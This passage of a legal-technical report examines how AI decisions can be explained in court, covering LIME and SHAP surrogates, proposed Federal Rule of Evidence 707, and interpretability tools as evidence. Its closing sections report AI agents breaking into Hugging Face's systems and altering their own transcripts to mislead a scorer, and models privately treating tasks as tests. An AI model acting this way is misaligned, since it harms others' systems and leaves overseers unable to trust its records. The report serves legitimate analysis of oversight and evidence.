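where ε is the most that any input's SHAP values vary, on average, among people with the same value for that input. Suppose the model outputs a probability and ε is 0.0001, so that SHAP values for people of the same age typically differ from their average by no more than 0.01. With 5 inputs, the surrogate's typical error is at most 0.05. With 20 inputs the limit is 0.20, and with 100 it is 1, which guarantees nothing about a probability. The actual error may be far smaller, and the lender can measure it by running both models. Even then, the figure is an average for the group and may not be right for the applicant.

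The cards rightly shift the work of interpretation from the applicant to the lender, but they also let the lender choose the group and write the card. Günther and colleagues have not yet tested whether the cards prevent misunderstandings.

### Checking an explanation without seeing the model

Refused applicants might try to check a lender's explanations by pooling them. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg (2024), in *Auditing Local Explanations is Hard*, worked out how many explanations they would need. In their framework, each explanation has a simple rule and a region around the person where the rule is supposed to match the model. The applicants know only their own data, decisions and explanations. To find out how often a rule is wrong, they need other people whose data fall inside its region.

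The number of cases needed grows roughly in proportion to 1/λ, where λ is the share of the population in the smallest region. If a region covers one applicant in 10,000, a consumer group with 1,000 letters would expect to find 0.1 other people in it, and would need about 100,000 letters to find ten. In an artificial example with d inputs, Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg prove that a linear explanation for certain cases must either be wrong for at least a sixth of its region or cover no more than 3^(1−d) of the population. With 20 inputs, that is less than one person in a billion.

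The result concerns estimating how reliable all the explanations are, but an applicant who can query the model may need only one invented case to refute her own explanation. The result also doesn't cover SHAP, which doesn't define a region in which its values are supposed to hold. Still, it implies that people probably couldn't check complicated models by comparing their letters, and Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg conclude that an auditor needs more access to the model.

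A cryptographic method has since made some checks possible without such access. With *ExpProof* (2025), a lender commits to a particular model and can't later change it unnoticed. The lender then supplies a zero-knowledge proof, which shows that a calculation is correct without revealing the secret data behind it. The applicant can use the proof to verify that the explanation came from the committed model.

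This would have helped in a case like *CK*, where the agency described a different calculation from the one behind the refusal. It also weakens the argument that trade secrecy justifies giving people nothing they can verify. But the proof only covers the calculation, so if the chosen method gives the missed payment a score of zero, *ExpProof* would certify that the zero was computed correctly.

### Fixing the method in advance

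A lender could give up much of its freedom to choose among explanations by committing to one method, with all its settings, before it decides any applications. Suppose the postcode harmed a group of applicants, and each of five respectable methods lists it as a reason for 60 percent of them. If the methods' omissions are independent, a lender that chooses a method after each refusal can leave the postcode out for 92 percent of the group, compared with 40 percent for a lender committed to one method. Real methods share some weaknesses, so their omissions would overlap more and the difference would be smaller.

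This answers the objection that the lender picks its reasons to suit the case. But the 40 percent would still not get the right reason, and a lender could still choose in advance whichever method tends to favour it, unless a regulator or a court-appointed expert made the choice. The lender would also still choose the model, which Bordt and colleagues count as another way to influence explanations. That is less worrying because the model makes the decisions, so a faithful explanation should change if the lender adopts a model that relies on income instead of postcodes.

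Disclosing the settings lets an opponent repeat the analysis and see how easily the result changes. For LIME, she needs the number of variations, the width of the neighbourhood and the random seed. For SHAP, she needs the sample size, the seed and the reference group. She also needs access to the original model and details of how the lender grouped inputs such as age. If two reasonable settings rank different reasons first, the court can't tell from the disclosure which is right, but the judge has a good reason to reject testimony that presents one of them as the only answer.

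The lender could also report fidelity for the individual case, so that a good average doesn't hide a poor explanation. In Patel's experiment, LIME's surrogate reproduced a median of only 54.5 percent of the variation in the model's output around each person, and less than half in one explanation out of five. But the median barely moved when the age bands changed the explanations, so fidelity would not have revealed the change. Fidelity also depends on LIME's settings. The median rose to 62 percent with the default option, which divides numerical inputs into bands, but the surrogate was then explaining bands instead of exact values.

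Leonelli (2026) argues in *Beyond Post-hoc Explanation* that none of this would make a decision contestable, because someone who challenges a LIME or SHAP explanation is challenging only an approximation of the model. This is largely right for an applicant who claims the refusal itself was unlawful, and she should focus on testing the original model. But if she is suing over the reasons in her letter, the approximation is the lender's own statement of why it refused her, and she may only have to show that it is false.

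## A rule for AI evidence: proposed US Federal Rule of Evidence 707

An expert who presents a LIME or SHAP analysis in a US federal court has to satisfy Rule 702, but a party that presents an AI system's output without an expert may not have to. The Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules, the group of judges and lawyers that drafts changes to the federal evidence rules, has proposed Federal Rule of Evidence 707, which would close this gap. The rule is not in force, and its drafts do not mention surrogate models. It raises a closely similar problem, though, because the current draft would ordinarily require an expert to explain how the system reliably produced its output, and for a complex system the expert may have only an approximation to offer.

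### Output without an expert

Judges already exclude experts who cannot explain how their AI tools reached their results. The agenda book that the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules (2026) compiled for its May meeting describes two examples. In *Jackson v. Nuvasive* (2025), an expert on patent damages relied on a program that scored the importance of each patent. He could not explain how it calculated the scores, and a federal judge in Delaware excluded his testimony. In *Matter of Weber* (2024), an expert had checked his figures with Microsoft Copilot but could not remember what he had typed or explain how Copilot reached its answers. The New York court tried Copilot itself and got a different figure each time it repeated a prompt.

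Without an expert, the same kind of output could face a much easier test. Suppose a police officer tells a jury that a facial recognition program picked out the defendant, but doesn't know how the program works. The prosecution must authenticate the result, which requires only enough evidence for a reasonable jury to find that it is what the prosecution says it is. If an expert presented the result, Rule 702 would require the judge to find that the method was more likely than not reliable.

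Daniel Capra, the law professor who drafts rules for the committee, gives *United States v. Gafford* (2025) as an example of this gap. A woman whose mail had not been arriving sent an Apple AirTag tracker to her own home by mail and followed it to the defendant's. She could not explain how it worked, but a federal appeals court accepted her testimony, which described a successful trial run. The example is weak because an AirTag mainly reports a location and might not count as AI under the current draft. In *United States v. Gogic* (2025), a federal judge in New York refused to accept spreadsheets of decrypted messages supported only by a vague certificate. A careful judge can therefore sometimes exclude doubtful output under the existing rules, though Capra thinks relying on rules that don't address reliability is risky.

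### From the 2025 draft to the redraft

The Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules' *Report to the Standing Committee* (2025) recommended publishing a first draft of the rule for comment, and it was published that August. The two-sentence draft applied Rule 702's four requirements to "machine-generated evidence" offered without an expert, if that evidence would fall under Rule 702 had a witness testified to it. The draft exempted the output of "simple scientific instruments".

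Of the 59 comments on the draft, 3 supported it without reservation, 27 supported it with changes and 27 opposed it. Many critics thought "machine-generated" could cover emails and dashcam videos. Capra replied that the draft covered only output that would be expert testimony if it came from a person. Other critics objected that nobody could tell which instruments were simple enough to be exempt, or feared that the rule would make it easier to use AI evidence without an expert.

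The Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules (2026) discussed three new versions in May. Version One required an expert to establish that the output was admissible. Version Three also required one at trial, so that the other side would have someone to cross-examine. The committee preferred Version Two, which makes these changes to the 2025 draft:

- It covers "artificial intelligence", defined as in a 2020 statute: a machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions for objectives set by people.
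- It writes out the four requirements instead of referring to Rule 702.
- It ordinarily requires an expert to explain how the system reliably produced the evidence, but lets a judge accept other proof "in exceptional circumstances".
- It requires reasonable notice to the other side.
- It drops the exemption for simple instruments and exempts facts that a judge may accept without proof, such as distances on Google Maps.

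Andrea Roth, the Berkeley law professor who first suggested the rule, noted that Version Two refers to "providing" an expert. She took this to mean that a written statement to the judge could be enough, in which case the jury might never see the expert.

The new definition of AI is broad enough that it probably covers a surrogate, which predicts what another model would output. If a lender had an employee give the jury a printed surrogate explanation, Rule 707 would probably apply, because a person who gave the same analysis would need to be an expert. The rule would not make the lender prove that its credit score was accurate every time an applicant sued, because a lender that offers the score only to show what it decided is not asking the jury to believe that the applicant would have defaulted.

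### What a judge would check

A committee note accompanies each federal evidence rule and guides judges who apply it. Under the note to the redraft, a judge would usually consider:

1. whether the inputs are good enough, including whether the training data represent the population involved in the case;
2. whether anyone has validated the system in circumstances sufficiently similar to the case;
3. what records the system keeps or deletes, and whether someone can reproduce or audit the output;
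4. whether people independent of the developer have evaluated the system, and whether they and the opponent have access to it, for instance through research licences;
5. whether the opponent has received enough information about how and why the system works, including what a human expert would have to disclose.

Only the first two were in the earlier version of the note. The third follows the wording of a comment by a lawyer, Robert Thies, and Roth proposed most of the remaining two.

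The additions address several problems from earlier cases. Houston's teachers could not reproduce their scores, and TrueAllele's makers had not tried to keep old versions of the program. The second question would have mattered in Daniel Gissantaner's case, where the disputed share of the DNA was very small.

But these are only factors for a judge to consider, and they do not give the opponent a right to query the system. One comment had asked for guidance on secret systems, but the note does not cover what a judge should do when a vendor refuses access because of trade secrets. The rule would give a defendant in Corey Pickett's position a good argument for excluding the output, but it would not give him an order to hand over the source code.

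The committee also acknowledges in the note that AI output may be harder to challenge than a human expert's testimony, since nobody can cross-examine it. An opponent could still present contrary data or show that the system had given inconsistent answers, as the court in *Weber* found with Copilot. The note suggests that judges consider telling jurors not to assume evidence is reliable just because a machine produced it.

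### Systems that nobody can explain

If nobody can explain how a system reached its result, the note advises judges to find "in most cases" that the party offering the result has not shown the method to be reliable. The party may overcome this by showing "through an expert" how the developers trained the system and by proving, for example with validation studies, that it has a low error rate. The words "through an expert" are new, as the 2025 note did not specify who had to show this.

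Legal scholars disagree about whether good test results should be enough to admit AI evidence. Andrew Jurs and Scott DeVito, in an article excerpted in the agenda book, argue that *Daubert* requires a judge to assess the method and not just the result. They want an expert to trace how the system reached its particular conclusion, which they think is impossible for neural networks. Neal Feigenson and Brian Carney would accept satisfactory independent testing. They cite the computer scientists Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig, who ask whether you would rather trust an aircraft that has never flown but has a detailed explanation of why it is safe, or one with 100 safe flights and no explanation.

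Most people would choose the second aircraft, but 100 safe flights don't rule out a high crash rate. An aircraft that crashed on 3 percent of its flights would still complete its first 100 safely about 5 percent of the time. Likewise, if a company validates a face-matching program on 10,000 pictures, but only 100 are as blurred as the one in the case, a perfect record on those 100 is still compatible with an error rate of up to about 3 percent. The error rate for all 10,000 may be much more precise, but it doesn't measure how accurate the program is on pictures as blurred as the one in the case.

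The committee's compromise is sensible. A ban on every system that nobody can explain would exclude some very accurate evidence, and an explanation alone cannot establish that a system is accurate. *Jackson* illustrates the second point. The patent expert did understand how another of his tools worked, but he weighted all its factors equally, with no reason to think that they reflected a patent's value. The judge found his use of that tool unreliable too.

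### Whether a surrogate explains the system

An expert who testifies about a surrogate already has to satisfy Rule 702, so Rule 707 would matter mainly when a party offered the original model's output and used the surrogate to explain it. The expert could then describe every branch of the decision tree without explaining the lender's model. Jurs and DeVito would require "fidelity", which they define as reasonably representing what the system did to produce the output. The tree's 94 percent match with the model's decisions does not meet this requirement of faithfulness.

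A judge could be more lenient. Another article in the agenda book proposes an "explainable-enough" standard, under which investigators would keep records that make their method as reproducible as technology allows. Capra thought the committee should consider the idea. A surrogate might meet this standard if the expert could document how they fitted it and where it failed.

The stricter reading fits the note better. The note has a separate route, through training and validation, for systems that nobody can explain. An expert can fit a surrogate to almost any system that gives outputs, so if a surrogate counted as an explanation, hardly any system would need that route. An expert who has only a surrogate should therefore have to show that the original model has a low error rate, just like an expert who has no explanation.

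When the error rate is already low, a surrogate is mainly useful for suggesting where the validation study could be misleading. Jurs and DeVito describe a program that learned to recognise horses by a copyright tag that appeared only on the horse pictures. The program would have a very low error rate if tested on more pictures from the same collection. An explanation that highlighted the tag would prompt someone to test the program on horse pictures without the tag, and those results, rather than the explanation, would be the evidence against it. A surrogate that missed the tag would be worse than none, because it might persuade the judge that the tests had covered everything important.

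When the dispute is about a model's reasons, validating the original model does not replace validating the explanation. A lender may prove that its model predicts defaults very well without showing why the model refused a particular applicant. If the lender offers a SHAP analysis as the reason, that analysis needs validating, and the note's second question suggests testing it on refused applicants similar to that applicant. Blattner and Spiess's experiments show how to run such tests.

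### The arguments over the rule

The Justice Department would prefer not to have Rule 707. It believes that parties rarely offer AI evidence without an expert, and that judges can already demand one when necessary. In its comment on the 2025 draft, the department also warned that a party might need two experts, one to defend the AI tool and another to draw conclusions from it. It feared tactical litigation too, because a ruling on a tool in one case could affect many later cases. The American Bar Association considers the rule redundant, according to LexVisio's *Federal Rules Committee Still Reviewing AI Expert Witnesses* (2026).

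Federal public defenders disagree that the rule is premature. Nicole Owens, who heads the defenders' office in Idaho, told the committee that defenders were already seeing such evidence. She distinguished between copying the contents of a phone, which may need no expert, and feeding them into an AI tool to find patterns or infer relationships between people. An expert would normally do that analysis. Roth added that a judge can currently admit it through an ordinary witness without applying Rule 702.

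Few examples have been published, and they do not show that juries often hear unreliable AI evidence in this way. But the department's worry about two experts is not a strong reason to leave the gap open. As Roth pointed out, parties already have these disputes when an expert relies on software. A party should not be able to avoid them by offering the software's output without an expert.

The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) supported the 2025 draft but wanted to require an expert in every case. It argued that police officers often present the results of investigative tools after learning only how to operate them. Documents about a tool's reliability tend to come from the company that sells it, and nobody can cross-examine a document. Capra replied that a strict requirement would not last, because better ways to validate AI without an expert may emerge. The redraft moves some way towards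 the ACLU's position and could go further without losing much, since even when a validation study's results are excellent, someone has to explain to a judge which conditions it covered.

The Washington Legal Foundation, which promotes free enterprise and limited government, opposed the draft as too weak. Its *WLF Counsels Rejection of Proposed New Federal Evidentiary Rule for AI* (2026) warned that the text would probably encourage unreliable evidence. The foundation objected to both vague terms that the committee later removed. It also argued that "more likely than not" is a suitable standard for experts because the other side can cross-examine them, but that computer output without an expert should have to meet a higher standard.

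Capra did not want to judge the same tool by different standards depending on whether an expert testified. That is reasonable when the judge decides whether the tool is reliable, but it does not fully answer the foundation, because the jury would still have less help finding the tool's weaknesses if no expert appeared. Version Three of the redraft would have dealt with this directly, though the committee recognised that it would leave Rule 707 with little to add to Rule 702.

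### Bellin's hearsay alternative

Jeffrey Bellin, a law professor at Vanderbilt, would instead expand the definition of hearsay to include statements by AI, according to Legal Theory Blog's *Bellin on Evidence Law's AI Problem* (2026). Hearsay is currently a statement that a person made out of court and that a party offers as true. Witnesses generally may not repeat hearsay, although there are many exceptions. At present, no rule squarely prevents a police officer from testifying that ChatGPT named the defendant as the culprit. Under Bellin's proposal, the officer could not do so unless an exception applied.

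The committee thought the hearsay rule was probably a poor fit because its remedy is cross-examination, and an AI system cannot be cross-examined. But courts exclude hearsay largely because the person who made the statement is not there to answer questions, so this objection is weaker than it looks. Bellin's proposal would also block the officer's testimony without a hearing on how ChatGPT works.

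The exceptions pose a harder problem. A company's routine records, for instance, are admissible unless the opponent shows that they are untrustworthy. If that exception applied to AI unchanged, a refused applicant might have to prove that the lender's automatically generated explanation was unreliable, whereas Rule 707 would require the lender to prove that it was reliable. Because the applicant usually has no access to the model, who has the burden of proof could decide the case.

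Neither proposal would change much for an expert who presents a surrogate. Bellin thinks the existing rules already require experts to show that the AI tools they use are reliable.

### The position at the end of 2026

On May 7, 2026, the committee postponed publishing the redraft for another round of comments. The changes were too large to adopt without further comment, but Judge James Dever, who chairs the supervising committee, suggested consulting technical experts and practising lawyers first. The members agreed unanimously to discuss Version Two at a small conference in the autumn, alongside a draft rule on deepfakes. They wanted advice on how to define AI, how parties can show that its conclusions are reliable, and whether a new rule is necessary.

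The committee scheduled its autumn meeting for October in Boston, according to PRIA's *Evidence Rules Advisors Schedule Boston October Gathering*. Lawyers for Civil Justice (LCJ), a group that represents companies and defence lawyers, wanted the conference to cover more than admissibility. In *Suggested Topics and Questions for Consideration by the Advisory Committee*, it asked whether the parties can meaningfully test AI evidence at trial when there is no expert to cross-examine.

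The committee does not appear to have published a decision since then. According to Bellin's summary, the federal proposal did not survive public comment, which is true of the 2025 wording but not of the redraft. But the outlook has worsened, and Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* describes officials as "inching toward mothballing" the project.

Even if the committee revives the rule, it will take years to take effect. The committee's chair, Judge Jesse Furman, said in May that a rule published in summer 2026 could not take effect before December 2028. On the same timetable, one published in 2027 could not take effect before December 2029. Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) similarly estimates more than three years. Until a rule takes effect, a lawyer who faces AI output without an expert can put the note's five questions to the judge, but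 only as suggestions from an unadopted draft.

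## What interpretability results would have to show in court

While Rule 707 is on hold, anyone who wants to prove why an AI model made a decision has to meet requirements that courts and legislators developed for other kinds of evidence. Interpretability research may eventually help, because it studies how the calculations inside a model lead to its outputs, whereas LIME and Kernel SHAP only compare inputs with outputs. No court is known to have ruled on an interpretability result. A leading method for language models works by building a surrogate of the model, so a court that heard such evidence would be judging a surrogate explanation.

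### Six tests

The existing rules and rulings suggest six tests for a result of this kind.

| Test | Evidence that would meet it | Legal demand it answers |
|---|---|---|
| It concerns the exact model version and input | An archived model, the full input and the settings, which together reproduce the original output | Rule 702's reliable application to the facts of the case; the *CK* duty to explain the procedure actually applied |
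| It is faithful for this decision | Changing the named cause in the original model changes the output as the explanation predicts | Regulation B's duty to give the factors actually considered or scored |
| Its error rate is known | Blind trials on decisions with a known cause, including some in which the suspected factor played no part | The error rate in *Daubert*; validation in similar circumstances, from the draft note to Rule 707 |
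| The opponent can reproduce it | Code, settings and access to the model, under a protective order if necessary | Due process, as the Houston court applied it to teachers' scores |
| The expert has tried rival explanations | A list of other possible causes, written before the analysis, with a test result for each | The notes to Rule 702, on obvious alternative explanations |
| The expert can state its limits plainly to a jury | A short account of how often the method is wrong and how much it leaves unexplained | Rule 702's requirement that testimony help the court |

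No authority imposes all six requirements together, and not every use of a tool has to meet them. A lender that offers an interpretability result as its reason for a refusal should have to meet all six. An applicant who uses the same tool only to decide which documents to request doesn't have to meet any, because she will prove her case with other evidence.

Experts may be unable to examine the model whose behaviour is in dispute. In July 2026, AI agents at OpenAI broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The evaluation group METR and the research organisation Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI investigating, mainly using about 1,300 transcripts. *Unread, Not Unreadable* (Henry, 2026) quotes METR's statement that it could not query the main model involved, and that OpenAI said its own researchers couldn't either. If a court asked why that model had acted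 as it did, an expert could test only some other model.

For a language model, the exact input includes the applicant's file, the company's standing instructions to the model, and any documents the system looked up. Someone has to have saved all of these.

On the second test, researchers sometimes require more than the law does. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) treats an explanation of how a model works as valid only if it refers to real entities inside the model, traces a continuous chain of causes and makes testable predictions. A refused applicant doesn't need the whole chain, and under *CK* it may be enough to tell her how a change in her data would have changed the result. Of the three requirements, testable predictions matter most in court because an opponent can check them.

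Judges may also require less than these tests. *Reliability and Admissibility of AI-Generated Forensic Evidence in Criminal Trials* (2026) argues that many AI tools can fail *Daubert* without thorough independent validation. But *Barriers to Evidence in AI-Related Cases and the Privatization of Proof* (2026), which compared rulings on TrueAllele, found that courts had overwhelmingly declined to order disclosure whether they applied *Frye* or *Daubert*. In *State v. Simmer*, the Nebraska Supreme Court applied *Daubert* and did not require independent testing of the source code. An expert might therefore get an interpretability result admitted based on its developer's own papers. The other side would then have to use the tests in cross-examination.

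### What an 85 percent success rate means

Suppose researchers prepare 200 decisions whose cause they know, for instance by training models to rely on a chosen factor, and a tool identifies the right cause in 170 of them. Its accuracy is 85 percent, with a 95 percent confidence interval of about 79 to 89 percent. An expert who reported this figure accurately to a jury could still mislead the jurors.

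Now suppose a forbidden factor drives 5 percent of a lender's refusals. The tool detects the factor in 85 percent of those cases and raises a false alarm in 10 percent of the others. For 1,000 refusals, the expected results are:

| | Factor drove the refusal | It did not | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool flags the factor | 42.5 | 95 | 137.5 |
| Tool does not flag it | 7.5 | 855 | 862.5 |
| Total | 50 | 950 | 1,000 |

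The tool flags about 138 refusals, and about 43 of those flags, or 31 percent, are correct. An applicant whose only evidence is a flag has therefore not shown that the factor more likely than not drove her refusal.

The uncertainty about the 85 percent detection rate hardly matters here. If the rate were 79 percent, 29 percent of the flags would be right, and if it were 89 percent, 32 percent would be. The false-alarm rate matters far more, because it applies to 950 people, while the detection rate applies to only 50. If the false-alarm rate were 2 percent, 69 percent of the flags would be right.

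The score of 170 out of 200 may not measure the false-alarm rate at all. If the forbidden factor was the true cause in all 200 decisions, the tool could not have flagged it wrongly. The researchers also need to test the tool on decisions in which the factor played no part. Even if they found 20 false alarms in 200 such decisions, the true false-alarm rate could be anywhere from about 7 to 15 percent, and the share of flags that are correct could be anywhere from about 23 to 40 percent.

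Other evidence can make a flag more persuasive. Like a DNA likelihood ratio, the flag multiplies the odds, here by 0.85 / 0.10 = 8.5. If the lender's records had already raised the probability from 5 to 20 percent, a flag would raise it to 68 percent.

The lender could use the same table to mislead, by citing the fact that fewer than 1 percent of the refusals the tool did not flag involved the factor. This defence is weaker than it sounds, because 95 percent of all the refusals, flagged or not, did not involve the factor.

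The test decisions must also resemble the disputed one. If only 20 of the 200 involved applicants like her, and the tool was right about 17 of those 20, the success rate is still 85 percent, but the interval runs from about 64 to 95 percent.

### Replacement models and circuit tracing

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. To choose each token, it passes the text through a series of layers. In each layer, an attention component moves information between positions in the text, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP) processes the information at each position. The intermediate results are long lists of numbers called activations, which are hard to interpret directly.

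Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, trained a second network to imitate the MLPs. It does so with up to 30 million "features", of which only a few hundred at most are typically active at any one token. Many correspond to something a person can recognise, such as an instruction to write a number ending in 5. The training minimises

Σ over layers of ‖y − ŷ‖² + λ · (penalty for active features)

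where y is the output of the original MLP, ŷ is the imitation, and λ sets how strongly the training favours using few features. Putting the imitation in place of the MLPs gives what the researchers call a replacement model. It is a surrogate model, though a more thorough one than a lender's decision tree, because it imitates the original's internal steps as well as its answers.

The best replacement for a small 18-layer model chose the same next token as the original for 50 percent of a varied set of test prompts. This figure is not directly comparable to the tree's 94 percent, because the tree chooses between only two answers and a language model chooses among thousands of tokens. The researchers also left out easy cases in which the original was at least 80 percent confident, so the match on ordinary text would probably be higher. Even so, a jury should hear that the replacement chose a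 different token from the original on half of these prompts.

To explain a single output, Ameisen and colleagues build a more exact surrogate for that prompt:

1. Run the original model on the prompt and record its attention patterns.
2. Hold those patterns fixed and add back whatever the imitation got wrong, as constants called error nodes.
3. Trace how much each feature contributed to the others and to the output, which gives an "attribution graph".
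4. Remove the less important parts. With the default settings, this cuts the number of nodes to about a tenth and the behaviour explained by about 20 percent.
5. Suppress or boost some features in the original model and see whether the effects agree with the graph.

After the second step, the surrogate reproduces the original model's output for this prompt exactly. Ameisen and colleagues warn that this does not guarantee that the two models use the same mechanisms. The corrections produce the exact match, so it does not prove accuracy, and neither does the fact that SHAP contributions add up to the score.

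The fifth step is better evidence of faithfulness because it tests the original model. When the researchers switched off features one at a time, the sizes of the effects on other features had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the graphs' estimates. They also made the same changes in the surrogate and the original. One layer later, the directions of the effects had a similarity of about 0.8, where 1 is a perfect match, but the discrepancies grew considerably over the following layers. These are causal tests, which an ordinary LIME analysis does not include. However, the results are averages, so they do not establish how often a graph identifies the right cause of a decision.

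An opposing expert would ask how the researchers chose their interventions. The researchers typically changed several features together, tried different layers and used the layer with the largest effect. That is a sensible way to look for a mechanism, but an expert presenting such evidence at trial should choose the layer before seeing the results or report the results for every layer tried.

Some graphs also omit the important step. The researchers asked the model a multiple-choice question about the year the Second World War ended, and it correctly chose option B, 1945. The graph traced the answer to a feature that favours B when the correct answer is marked "B", but did not show how the model had identified 1945 as correct. That happened in the attention patterns, which the method holds fixed. A lender's expert using such a graph could end up saying only that the model refused an applicant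 because an internal feature favoured refusal.

In another example, the model refused a garbled request to write malicious software. Almost all the nodes for the garbled words were error nodes, so the researchers could not trace where the refusal came from. This failure is visible in the graph, and an expert can be made to admit it on cross-examination. A wrong label is harder to notice. The researchers found that they had mislabelled several features used in addition, but only because they could check every combination of two numbers. One feature they had labelled as representing sums ending in 5 actually responds to adding numbers ending in 6 and 9. Nobody can check every possible loan application in the same way to find out whether a feature represents ethnicity or only neighbourhood.

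An opposing party can already reproduce a circuit-tracing analysis on some models. Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) announced free software for models whose weights are public, and *Circuit-Tracer* (2025) reports tests on models with up to 14 billion parameters. For a company's private model, the opposing party would need access to the model's internal activations and to the surrogate trained to imitate it, which goes beyond the right to send the model queries.

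### Two analysts and one model

Access is not enough to pass the fourth test if two competent analysts reach different conclusions. Mahale (2026), in *Explanation Multiplicity*, measured how often this might happen with circuit discovery, a related method that looks for the small set of internal connections responsible for a behaviour. The model was GPT-2 small, an old and simple language model, and its task was to work out which of two people named in a sentence should be named next.

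Mahale took every setting from published software and combined the settings in 15,840 ways, of which 7,561 produced a circuit. A fixed program then turned each circuit into the sort of statement that a company might file under the EU's AI Act. If n settings out of N lead to a given statement, the chance that two different settings lead to different statements is

F = 1 − Σ n(n − 1) / ( N(N − 1) )

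where the sum runs over all the statements. F was 73.2 percent. The most common statement, from 41 percent of the settings, attributed the behaviour mainly to the model's early layers. The next most common, from 28 percent, attributed it to the late layers.

Mahale also produced statements for the person affected, such as a refused applicant, who would not care which layers were responsible. These statements start with the part of the input that mattered. The simplest version had two possible answers, one given by about 73 percent of the settings and the other by 27 percent, so two analysts who chose settings at random would contradict each other about 40 percent of the time.

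The most influential setting was the measure used to judge the circuits, and agreeing on it in advance reduced F only to 59.4 percent. Under Mahale's own proposal, which is more useful to a court, an analyst may rely on a statement only if a large enough share of the defensible settings, such as 80 or 95 percent, supports it. No statement in the study reached 80 percent.

The study covers one small model and one task, and Mahale does not claim that the result holds for larger ones. Real analysts also don't choose settings at random. One of the four measures supplied 52 percent of the remaining circuits, because most of the circuits from the other three were rejected. Still, among circuits of equal size, the statements disagreed 27 percent of the time, compared with 42 percent for randomly drawn circuits. The method therefore does better than chance, but one expert's circuit is weak evidence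 until others have tried reasonable alternatives.

*Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* (2026) proposes a checklist for claims about circuits and a tool that uses a language model to look for evidence of each item in the written explanation. These could help a lawyer notice that an expert has skipped a test, but they can't establish that the tests the expert describes were any good.

### Tools that turn internal activity into text

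A newer method produces sentences instead of graphs. Anthropic's natural language autoencoders, described by Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, use two modified copies of the model under study. The first, V, turns an activation h into a short text. The second, R, has to reconstruct the activation from that text alone. Training minimises the average of

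‖h − R(V(h))‖²

so the first copy learns to write texts that help the second. The finished tools recovered 60 to 80 percent of the variation in the activations.

That figure measures how well the text works as a code for the activation, not how many of its sentences are true. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues point out that the formula does not require the text to be readable or related in meaning to the activation. The texts are readable largely because the researchers first trained both copies on ordinary summaries written by another model.

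Some of the sentences are false. In one case, an explanation wrongly described the prompt as containing a phrase about a white jacket. Anyone can catch that mistake by reading the prompt, but a false statement about the model's internal reasoning is much harder to catch. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) acknowledges that the explanations "can be wrong" and says its researchers read them for general themes, which they then try to confirm by other methods. The explanations are usually more reliable about themes than about specifics. This is a serious weakness in a lawsuit, where the court may need to know whether the model used an applicant's postcode or her bank branch, not just that it used something about where she lives.

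The researchers did find causal evidence for some of the texts. When Claude Opus 4.6 was completing a rhyming couplet, the text for the end of the first line suggested that the model would end the second with "rabbit". The researchers changed the text's references to a rabbit into references to a mouse, converted the edit back into a change in the activation, and let the model continue. It switched to the new rhyme roughly half the time. This is the kind of evidence the second test requires, although an opponent would ask about the cases in which the rhyme didn't switch.

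The tools have been most convincing as a source of leads. An early version of the same model sometimes answered English prompts in Russian. The tool's texts suggested that the model was treating the user as a native Russian speaker. When the researchers changed "vodka" to "champagne" in one prompt, the model still answered in Russian. They then found faulty training examples that paired prompts translated into English with replies left in other languages. A litigant with a similar lead would know which training data to request, and could offer that data as evidence instead of the tool's text.

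Anthropic has also tried the tools on a known cause, as the third test requires. Its researchers trained a model to have a hidden motivation behind dozens of odd habits, such as adding chocolate to every recipe. An automated investigator that could use the tools, but not the training data, identified the motivation 12 to 15 percent of the time, compared with less than 3 percent with other interpretability tools. This is a large improvement, but the investigator still missed the motivation in at least 85 percent of attempts, so a company could not use a failed search of this kind to show that its model had no hidden motive.

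Anthropic's *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) describes a growing need to improve, evaluate and deploy monitors that inspect a model's activations directly. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) is cautious about monitoring in general. Its *Technical primer* (2026) describes many techniques as new and their limits as "poorly understood".

A tool that is good enough for monitoring may not be good enough to support a verdict. A monitor that is wrong about two alerts in three may still be worth having if somebody investigates each alert. The Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules lists "function creep", the use of a process for purposes its makers did not intend, among the problems with AI evidence. Using a monitor's alert as proof in court would be an example.

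Courts should not expect a complete explanation of how a large model works soon. Lindsey's team has shifted from trying to explain whole networks to safety work that could be useful within 6 to 18 months. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* describes a similar change at Google DeepMind in 2025. The new priorities may suit litigants better, because Lindsey wants to investigate particular incidents and explain their causes publicly.

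### When the model states its own reasons

Many language models write out their reasoning before they answer, but this text may leave out what influenced the answer. A lender could still offer the text as the reason for a refusal. It would be easy to read, and because the model wrote it before the decision, it would avoid the objection in *Chenery* to reasons given afterwards.

Some of the evidence for this comes from Anthropic's safety tests. One test checked whether Claude would do something destructive while writing code. The activity-to-text tool found signs 16 percent of the time that Claude was treating the task as a test, though its written reasoning never mentioned this. The figure was 26 percent on a standard set of programming problems and under 1 percent in real conversations that users had agreed to share.

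These figures depend on a tool whose output is sometimes made up, and nobody can check directly what a model internally represents. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore tested the tool indirectly by making the test prompts more realistic. The signs became less frequent, as expected if the tool was measuring something real. The results are reasonable evidence that a model's stated reasoning can be incomplete, but they do not show that the stated reasons were false. Incompleteness could be enough in a dispute over a US credit refusal, since a lender may not omit a principal reason.

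Written reasoning may also become less informative. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. Lindsey adds that OpenAI found GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's.

A transcript might not even be authentic. According to the METR findings Henry quotes, the agents in the Hugging Face incident researched how to alter or delete their own transcripts because they believed a scorer would read them. About 7 percent of the transcripts METR evaluated contained successful alterations, all small. A company that wants to rely on a transcript should be able to show that it kept the transcript where the agent could not change it.

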